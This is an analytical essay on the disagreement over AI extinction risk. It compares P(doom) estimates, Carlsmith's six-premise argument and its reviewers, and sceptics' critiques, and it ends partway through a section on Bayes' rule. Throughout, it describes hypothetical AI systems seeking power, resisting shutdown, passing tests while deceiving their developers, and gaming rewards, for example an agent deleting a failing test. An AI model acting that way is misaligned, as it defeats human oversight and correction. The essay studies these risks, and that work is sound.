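# Why arguments for AI risk often fail to persuade technically informed sceptics

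## The dispute and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. AI developers have argued over the danger for decades. Some people who know the technology well think such a catastrophe is quite likely within their lifetimes, while others with similar training put the probability at a fraction of one per cent or refuse to give a number. The two camps have no agreed names. In this report, "the concerned" are people who give AI-caused catastrophe a substantial probability, usually several per cent or more, and "sceptics" are people who give it a very low probability or reject the reasoning behind the higher estimates.

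The dispute became general news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and his earlier employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views.

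### What the concerned fear and what sceptics deny

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe: people could use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or they could lose control of the AI itself. Most of the argument between the concerned and the sceptics is about loss of control, and following it requires three technical terms.

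Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A system that could replace an accountant, a programmer and a research chemist would be a fair candidate, while a chess program is too narrow to qualify. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. If a programmer tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass and the agent deletes the test, that is a small failure of alignment. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek similar means. A system that runs a factory and one that proves theorems have different goals, but both could use more computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off.

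The fear is that developers will build AGI, or something well beyond it, before they have solved alignment. The system would then pursue an aim nobody intended and resist correction, because resources and continued operation help with almost any aim. Many of the concerned add that AI may speed up AI research itself until people can no longer follow it. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Coxon's version, in which superhuman systems can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Some of the concerned mean literal extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he had in mind "the last human drawing the last breath" and thought this the most likely outcome (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

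Sceptics seldom claim that an AI catastrophe is impossible. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, calls it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or tampering with the climate. According to *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), they wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out", but that each would require human action and that anyone attempting one would face significant constraints. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, so the two sides are mostly arguing about machines that do not exist yet.

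Scepticism about extinction is also no guide to a person's politics. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist joining the Harvard Kennedy School, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he is relatively unworried about rogue superintelligence but still supports a pause in AI development (Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*).

### How far apart the estimates are

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. "Doom" has no fixed meaning, and a figure is of little use without a stated outcome and deadline. Most of the published figures for individuals appear in the news reports above. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites medians from two forecasting studies, one of which drew on superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports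 forecasts made by AI systems in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, gives a second figure for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks.

| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
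| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | reported September 2026 | "doom", not further defined | none stated | 99.99% | Axios |
| Hinton, personal view | 2024 | "the existential threat" | none stated | over 50% | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Hinton, usual figure | reported September 2026 | human extinction | none stated | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | 25% | Axios |
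| Hubinger | September 2026 | all humans die | within a decade | over 10% | Axios |
| Median of a "concerned" group | 2023 | existential catastrophe | 2100 | 25% | Lohn |
| Median of a "skeptic" group | 2023 | existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.1% | Lohn |
| Median superforecaster | 2022 | human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Lohn |
| AI forecasters | reported October 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | under 0.5%; under 5% | Harford |

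The "concerned" and "skeptic" medians, taken before the two groups spent eight weeks arguing with each other, differ by a factor of 250.

Few of these rows measure the same thing. Amodei's 25% covers outcomes that leave plenty of people alive. The AI forecasters' figures are for the death of roughly a tenth of humanity, which extinction would include, so their probability of extinction cannot be higher. The estimates also have different deadlines, which can make a disagreement look smaller than it is. Anyone who gives 10% for extinction by 2036 must give at least 10% for extinction by 2100, so Hubinger's probability for 2100 is at least 26 times the median superforecaster's, and probably more. Someone can also give a low figure for this century and a much higher one for a longer period. 80,000 Hours noted in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics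 see a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years.

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing the estimates directly for these reasons. It groups people by whether they think external controls on an AI system would be enough to keep it safe, and treats their estimates as secondary. That seems the better approach, because two people can arrive at 10% through quite different reasoning.

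Medians also don't show how much individual forecasts vary. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But among the 88 superforecasters, the highest answer was roughly a hundred billion times the lowest nonzero one. It is hard to believe that answers near the low end measure anything very precisely.

### What a probability of doom can mean

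A weather forecaster can check a 10% chance of rain against other days that got the same forecast, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Hinton told CNN that anyone who puts a number on the danger is "really just making a wild guess", and that applies to his own numbers too. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

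Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a six-sided die to illustrate the difficulty. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? A reasonable answer is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But if the question is how much confidence in a star the evidence justifies, the answer is 1/6, because you know of one star among six sides. And if the question is how likely a star could be, the answer is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars.

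A single probability describes the randomness of the roll well, but it does not show how much is unknown about the hidden sides. Lohn borrows two terms from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim (1/6 for the star), and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim from 1 (4/6). The gap between them represents ignorance.

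To apply this to AI, Lohn splits a person's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will come (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The ordinary probability depends on the first two alone:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6 and N is 2/6, which gives 1/3 as before. If a person reports a P(doom) of 25%, the three parts might be 0.25, 0.75 and 0. This person claims to know everything relevant and to have found that the evidence favours safety by three to one. The parts might instead be 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, in which case the person knows next to nothing and the 25% comes from comparing two very small amounts of evidence. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second, but a minister who hears only "25%" cannot tell which case applies.

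The 250-fold gap between the two groups in the table could in principle arise in the same way. If the sceptics assign 0.0005 to C, 0.4995 to N and 0.5 to ignorance, their probability is 0.1%. If the concerned assign the same 0.0005 to C, but 0.0015 to N and 0.998 to ignorance, their probability is 25%. Both groups would then find the case for catastrophe equally strong, and would differ only over the case against it and how much anyone knows. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked these people the extra questions, and Lohn thinks the reasons they gave point to some real difference in Belief as well.

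Lohn admits that the method also has problems. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both assign the remainder entirely to ignorance, the standard rules combine their estimates into a Belief of 32%. If both assign it to safety, the combined Belief drops to 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule. And a person who cannot sensibly estimate the chance of catastrophe may be no better at estimating the strength of the evidence for it. A plain probability is also useful to someone who has to bet on the star, because they need odds and "somewhere between 17% and 67%" does not supply them. A person's P(doom) can therefore indicate what they would stake, though others can learn very little from it about what that person knows.

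### Three kinds of sceptic

Some sceptics have not heard the argument. Many of the millions who saw Coxon's post in September 2026 had never heard that researchers discuss extinction, and a programmer who builds payment systems may have read no more about the subject than anyone else. A clear explanation might change these sceptics' minds.

Other sceptics understand both the technology and the argument for AI risk, but reject one of the argument's premises. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that a design for a lethal virus is a long way from a working virus, because assembly depends on sequence, temperature and order, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject more of the argument. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*,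 a rebuttal from the AI Futures Project, lists six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is not an engineer but has debated the subject for years, rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. He also thinks doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

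A third group rejects the framing, or the use of probabilities. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that otherwise they resemble religious arguments. Vermeer calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions. Harford argues that forecasters earn trust by choosing a measurable outcome, setting a deadline and waiting, which doesn't help if the outcome is everyone's death. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the whole story on the public. Some sceptics belong to more than one group. Vermeer, for example, doubts extinction forecasts in general, but he has also examined particular routes to extinction and found obstacles to them.

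This grouping sorts sceptics by where they disagree with the argument. Morris (2026), in *VET*, instead sorts public talk about AI into narratives of hype, doom, denial and normalcy. A sceptic from any of the three groups might repeat the denial or normalcy narrative.

The main subject here is the informed sceptic who rejects a premise. This is the hard case, because neither ignorance of the argument nor distaste for numbers explains the disagreement. Three more terms help to describe it. A background assumption is a belief about AI, the world or good reasoning that a person brings to an argument and that the argument does not defend. An economist, for example, may assume that new technologies need decades to change an economy. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. A doctor who knows that one patient in a thousand has a disease starts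 at 0.1% before reading the test result. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the matter in dispute. In Casper's conversation with Shapira, the crux was how high the ceiling on intelligence is, because a takeover looks much harder if machines cannot get very far above human ability.

### Soundness, persuasion and what a listener ought to believe

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Whether it persuades also depends on the audience, and whether it ought to persuade a given listener depends on what that listener has good reason to believe. For example, a jury is right to doubt a witness with a long record of lying, even if he happens to be telling the truth this time.

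People on both sides of the AI dispute mix these questions together. In his reply to Pinker, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that each generation of language models has been more capable than the last and that nobody has a good reason to expect the improvement to stop at the human level. This argument bears on whether a premise is true. He also goes through Pinker's doubts about such progress from 2019 onwards and calls his public writing "dishonorable". The charge of dishonour has no bearing on what machines can do, and the failed predictions are mostly evidence about how far to trust Pinker's judgement, though they also count somewhat against the theory that produced them.

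Suspicion of the AI companies also doesn't settle whether the case for AI risk is sound. Hubinger's warning came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and some people took it for marketing. A reader who agrees with them has reason to discount Hubinger's word, but would still need other evidence to determine whether a misaligned system would resist shutdown. The number of people persuaded doesn't settle the question either. If a hundred engineers hear the case and ninety-five remain unconvinced, the case may be weak, or the engineers may be wrong to dismiss it.

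## The arguments usually cited and the premises they ask readers to supply

Whether those engineers are right depends partly on which argument they heard. People concerned about AI risk have published several arguments for the same conclusion since 2008, and each requires the reader to accept different premises.

### Five versions of the argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version, *The Basic AI Drives*, in 2008. It runs roughly as follows:

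1. A sufficiently advanced AI will pursue goals.
2. For almost any goal, an AI does better if it keeps running, protects the goal from changes, improves itself and gathers resources.
3. So an advanced AI will tend to do these things unless its designers take care to prevent it.

Omohundro's example was a chess robot that would have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. People who build software tend to doubt the premise that such a machine would reason about being switched off. An ordinary chess program searches through positions and outputs a move, and nothing in it represents an off switch.

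The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually everything, in a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee decent goals. For example, a chess program designed to lose would not start trying to win if it became more intelligent. Bostrom's other premises are that very different goals all give an agent reason to seek power (instrumental convergence) and that a superintelligence could take that power. He concludes that a superintelligence is dangerous unless someone has given it the right goal.

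Many sceptics accept the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle, but not as a claim about what will happen in practice. Joseph Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that intelligence and particular goals could still occur together very often among the systems people actually build. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a catalogue of sceptics' objections, lists this one as "An AI is not Pulled at Random from the Mind Design Space".

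In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the danger lies in the objectives people give machines. People cannot write down everything they care about, and a machine that pursues a written objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. The result gets worse as the machine becomes more capable. Russell's standard illustration is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell also imagines a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to test drugs.

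The usual objection is that a machine able to organise this could also tell that nobody wanted it. But simple systems do make this kind of mistake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. A sceptic will answer that this agent, unlike a large language model, had no idea what tomatoes are for.

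Engineers now train neural networks by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing most objectives down. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann adapted the argument to this practice in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Human raters cannot check everything a capable model does, so training partly rewards whatever looks good to them. The model may then learn goals that fit its training but differ from what the developers wanted. It may also have situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines as knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Such a model could behave well until misbehaving would serve its goals, so ordinary training could produce a power-seeking model that passes its tests.

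The doubtful premise is that training gives a model lasting goals of its own rather than a large stock of habits. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. It is hard to say whether that was a goal or a habit, and the agent was very simple.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the boldest of these arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI by training it and cannot choose what it ends up wanting, just as natural selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception. They think a superintelligence would almost certainly want something that leaves no room for people, and that it would win any conflict with them. They also argue that nobody can practise on such an AI beforehand, because the first one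 able to kill everyone will differ from all the AIs that people have safely studied.

Sceptics with an engineering background are most likely to resist the part about practice. Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail, and someone who expects AI to improve gradually expects plenty of failures to learn from. This objection depends on whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, is gradual. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already debating takeoff in 2008.

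Some writers have complained that the case for AI risk keeps shifting. Carlsmith thinks the basic idea has stayed the same, that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reason to disempower people if their objectives were wrong. Both observations seem fair. The conclusion has hardly changed, but the argument for it now relies less on a theory of rational agents and more on a theory of what training does. A machine-learning researcher who rejected Bostrom's version in 2014 may have had good reasons and still have no answer to the version from 2022.

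### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the argument out in enough detail for readers to assign a probability to each step. It concerns AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is reasonably accurate about what they would gain from having power over people.

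Each of his figures assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column multiplies the figures as the argument goes along.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: by 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
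| High-impact failure: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so people could survive one.

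He thinks two of his own premises are more likely false than true. On alignment difficulty, he worries that training selects systems for measurable behaviour while nobody directly controls or understands their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Strong selection against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the system is actively deceiving its developers. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of ending human control. Serious accidents also tend to bring recalls, laws and treaties, as nuclear accidents did. However, careful developers may lose out to reckless ones, and a patient system could behave well for years after its release.

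The other doubts are smaller. The 20% doubt about incentives mostly reflects the chance that collections of specialised tools will do the work, without any single system that plans and understands power. The 65% for high-impact failure allows for earlier, milder failures that could make people more cautious.

Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable". His central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and trying low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to over 10%. He also admits that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it, and that stories this specific about the future generally turn out wrong.

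The result is very sensitive to a reader's general attitude. If a sceptic finds each of the six premises half as likely as Carlsmith does, the result is divided by 64, which leaves 0.08%. If another reader has half of Carlsmith's doubts about each premise, so that 65% becomes 82.5%, 40% becomes 70%, and so on, the result is 29%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 365, although neither reader has found a fact or an error that the other missed. They also happen to be close to the 2023 medians of 0.1% for the "skeptic" group and 25% for the "concerned" group. Those groups were forecasting to 2100 and nobody knows whether they reasoned this way, but a modest difference in attitude, applied to six premises, is enough to produce a gap of that size.

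### What informed readers made of it

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the report, and twelve let it publish their probabilities. They included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, among them Soares, Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, organised a separate review by superforecasters, and their row shows the medians from May 2023. Figures are percentages, and a dash means the reviewer gave no figure for that premise.

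| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
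| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
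| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | – | over 77 |

Soares used a shorter argument. Assuming only that APS systems are feasible, he gave a 95% probability to something like alignment difficulty, and 95% to catastrophe if that premise holds. The anonymous computer scientist may have misread the catastrophe premise.

Carlsmith's reviewers read the same report and answered nearly the same questions, yet their highest overall probability is more than three million times the lowest. Without the two lowest estimates, the ratio is about 190. Unfamiliarity with the argument cannot explain this spread, and neither can the vagueness of "doom", because Carlsmith specified the outcome and the deadline. He acknowledges that some of his premises are still imprecise, and several reviewers asked for clearer definitions of planning and strategic awareness.

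Kokotajlo's estimates for the six premises multiply to about two million times Thorstad's. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 750 and disempowerment for a factor of 190, while the other four premises together account for only 14. The two nearly agree about whether people will be able to build such systems by 2070, and disagree mainly about whether the systems will be hard to align and whether people could stop one that went wrong.

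Similar totals can come from very different views. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, but expects serious trouble if they do and alignment turns out to be hard. The engineer gives APS systems a 90% chance and thinks alignment is probably hard, but expects early warnings to prevent a major failure. If Wallace became as confident as the engineer that the technology is coming, and changed nothing else, his total would rise to about 15%. The engineer's total would barely change, since 90% cannot go up much. An argument about the pace of progress might therefore persuade Wallace but have little effect on the engineer.

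The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty, but far lower ones for high-impact failure and disempowerment. They apparently expect people to build dangerous systems and then cope with them. They gave only 40% to catastrophe. That estimate is largely a moral judgement about how bad a future under AI control would be, and a record of accurate forecasts is little help in making it.

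### Does a long argument make its conclusion unlikely?

Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who distrusts doomsday scenarios because they involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which could fail and prevent the apocalypse. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a later survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, call this incorrect, arguing that AI already does harm and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. Their reply misses Shermer's point, because harm today does not show that the remaining steps towards extinction will happen.

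Shermer is right that a conclusion cannot be more probable than the least probable step it requires. But having many steps does not by itself make a conclusion unlikely. If six premises are each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all six are true is 53%. Carlsmith's total is low mainly because he assigns 40% each to the premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

A better answer to Shermer is that the steps are correlated. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then the systems must be powerful and the usual safeguards must have failed, so disempowerment is much more likely than it seems today. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to account for this, since each is conditional on the earlier premises. But readers may find these conditional probabilities hard to judge, because they have to imagine a world in which four alarming things have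 already happened and may keep picturing the present one instead.

There are some signs that this happens. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for all six being true was 1%. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Each gap could have another explanation, because multiplying medians need not give the median of the products, and Kokotajlo's total may include catastrophes that do not fit the premises. If Carlsmith did fail to imagine the later steps properly, and should have given high-impact failure 90% instead of 65% and disempowerment 80% instead of 40%, his total would rise from 5% to 14%, which is still far below Soares's estimate.

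People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so an author can lower the overall probability just by splitting the argument into more premises. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tested for it by rewriting his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. They multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as his earlier estimate. This is weak reassurance, because he already knew that estimate and was trying to be consistent with it.

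A sceptic who halves the probability of each of the three premises in the short version divides the total by 8 instead of 64 and ends up at 0.6%, seven times higher than with the long version. The effect of finding each step half as convincing therefore depends on how the argument is divided into steps. People concerned about AI risk cannot simply prefer the short version, though, because, as Carlsmith says, condensing an argument into a few premises can hide how much has to be true for it to work.

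The other common reply to Shermer is that many routes lead to catastrophe, so blocking one does not help much. Carlsmith agrees that his figure is a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without satisfying all six premises. Lifland gave 30% to Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% to existential catastrophe from AI by any route. AI Impacts, a research group, describes a route that needs no misaligned AI, in which AI gives some people far more power and they use it to create a future that most others would consider a catastrophe. But it also notes that human values may be fairly similar, and that this argument applies to anything that empowers people.

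Five independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a combined chance of 23%, but five with a 0.08% chance each would give only 0.4%. The reply therefore does little to persuade a reader who finds every route far-fetched. The routes also aren't independent. Most of them need very capable AI, and anyone who shares Wallace's 10% estimate for that cannot get above 10% by adding more routes that depend on it.

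In Carlsmith's version of the argument, humanity is safe if any one premise is false. Soares and Lifland prefer to reverse the argument and list what must go right for humanity to be safe. For instance, developers must solve alignment, everyone with a powerful system must use the solution, and nobody must steal a system and remove the solution from it. Three such requirements at 80% each leave a 51% chance of safety. Shermer's objection would then count against the optimists. The answer depends heavily on which outcome is given the long list of conditions, and readers will often choose that outcome from their general sense of how the world works before they consider any premise.

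### Objections to the premises

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who has long studied AI risk, wrote one of the most thorough critiques, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She reduces the case to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals could take control. She finds gaps in all three, though she thinks some may be fillable.

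Grace's doubt about goals starts from the definition of a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever best serves a single measure of value. Such an agent has reason to control everything that might help, which makes most goals deadly. But no physical system can do the necessary calculations, so every real agent falls short to some degree. Grace imagines AI that tidies a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. If something close to a maximiser tends to go badly wrong whenever its goal is slightly off, customers have a reason to buy the system that just tidies. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

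On bad goals, Grace asks how far an AI's values can differ from ours before the result is a disaster. People's values differ too, and nobody treats every difference as a threat to the species. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component such as boredom could produce a worthless future. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks very wrong. Yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its trainers' values.

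Her third set of objections is about power. People dominate the planet largely because they share and store what they learn, so a machine somewhat smarter than one person should not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Carlsmith concedes something similar about the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees, noting that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

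Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers her objections or that they don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. This works quite well against her point about maximisers, since Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation and requires only that a system make plans and understand what power is good for. Grace also weakens her own point about society, because she expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. One of the futures she described in August 2022, an economy with little demand for agents, looks less plausible now that AI companies sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Her point about faces has held up better. Answering it requires describing a set of values that an AI could plausibly learn from human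 data and that would also be ruinous, and pointing out that training is imperfect doesn't do that.

Thorstad concentrates on instrumental convergence, which he thinks people state in a weak form and then use in a strong one. The weak claim is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he doubts that this is only because they expect to fail.

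People concerned about AI risk usually get from the weak claim to the strongest one by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it is no cause for worry. The argument needs a system that places far too little value on human control, or so much value on some other goal that nothing else matters to it. He finds no real system with goals misplaced to nearly that degree. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its cancer research, as in Russell's example. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

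The interview with GPT-4o is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. It is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but as Carlsmith argues, knowing what people mean by "good" does not make a system care about it. A dangerous system would also give the reassuring answer, as Thorstad acknowledges when he remarks that a system planning to disempower humanity would hardly tell us.

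Some theorists have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. According to Thorstad, they did so because informal arguments had failed to persuade opponents. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified case, an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being off. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. The off state has the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does better by staying on. This share grows with the number of states the agent can reach by staying on.

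Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not establish the strongest claim either. In the simple case, staying on is a long way from disempowering humanity. The proportion also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, as if developers chose rewards at random, when in fact they work hard to produce some arrangements and avoid others.

If Thorstad is right, people worried about AI risk rely on a premise they have not proved, but it could still be true. As a reviewer, he gave the premise that alignment is difficult a probability of 0.1%, and justifying a number that low requires much more than showing that nobody has established the premise. A reader persuaded by his criticism might cut Carlsmith's estimate for that premise from 40% to 10%. This would lower the total to a 1.3% chance of permanently losing control, which would still worry most people. Even so, his paper and Grace's critique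 show that someone can study the argument closely and reject it for reasons other than ignorance or denial.

The objections that circulate in newspapers and on social media are weaker. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct three of them step by step. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They find little evidence for this, since politicians have kept passing laws about deepfakes, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains the surge in AI investment better than talk of doom does. Even if the warnings do distract people, they could still be true. The second objection is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, so fixing those failings makes research on AI takeover unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need such research to find out which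 failings matter.

The third objection, which is about AI itself, is that before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it run the economy or give it access to weapons, and then fail to switch it off, and they could choose differently at any of these points. Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can make important choices before a superintelligence exists, but doubt that people could control it afterwards. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence is better than people at almost everything, including persuasion and finance, so it could probably get resources without their help and persuade them not to stop it.

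This reply depends heavily on the definition. A sceptic who doubts, as Grace does, that any machine will be that far ahead of people with good tools has no reason to accept it, and the off switch remains a serious answer for the machines such a sceptic expects. Carlsmith himself allows for this, giving people a 60% chance of keeping some control even after misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage.

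## Why shared evidence need not bring agreement

Tests on more capable machines may not settle these objections, because two careful people can interpret the same results differently. One can calculate how far apart their views can remain using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

### How evidence changes a probability

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, because for every chance that the claim is true there are three that it is false. To take account of a piece of evidence, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

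new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

A ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it alone.

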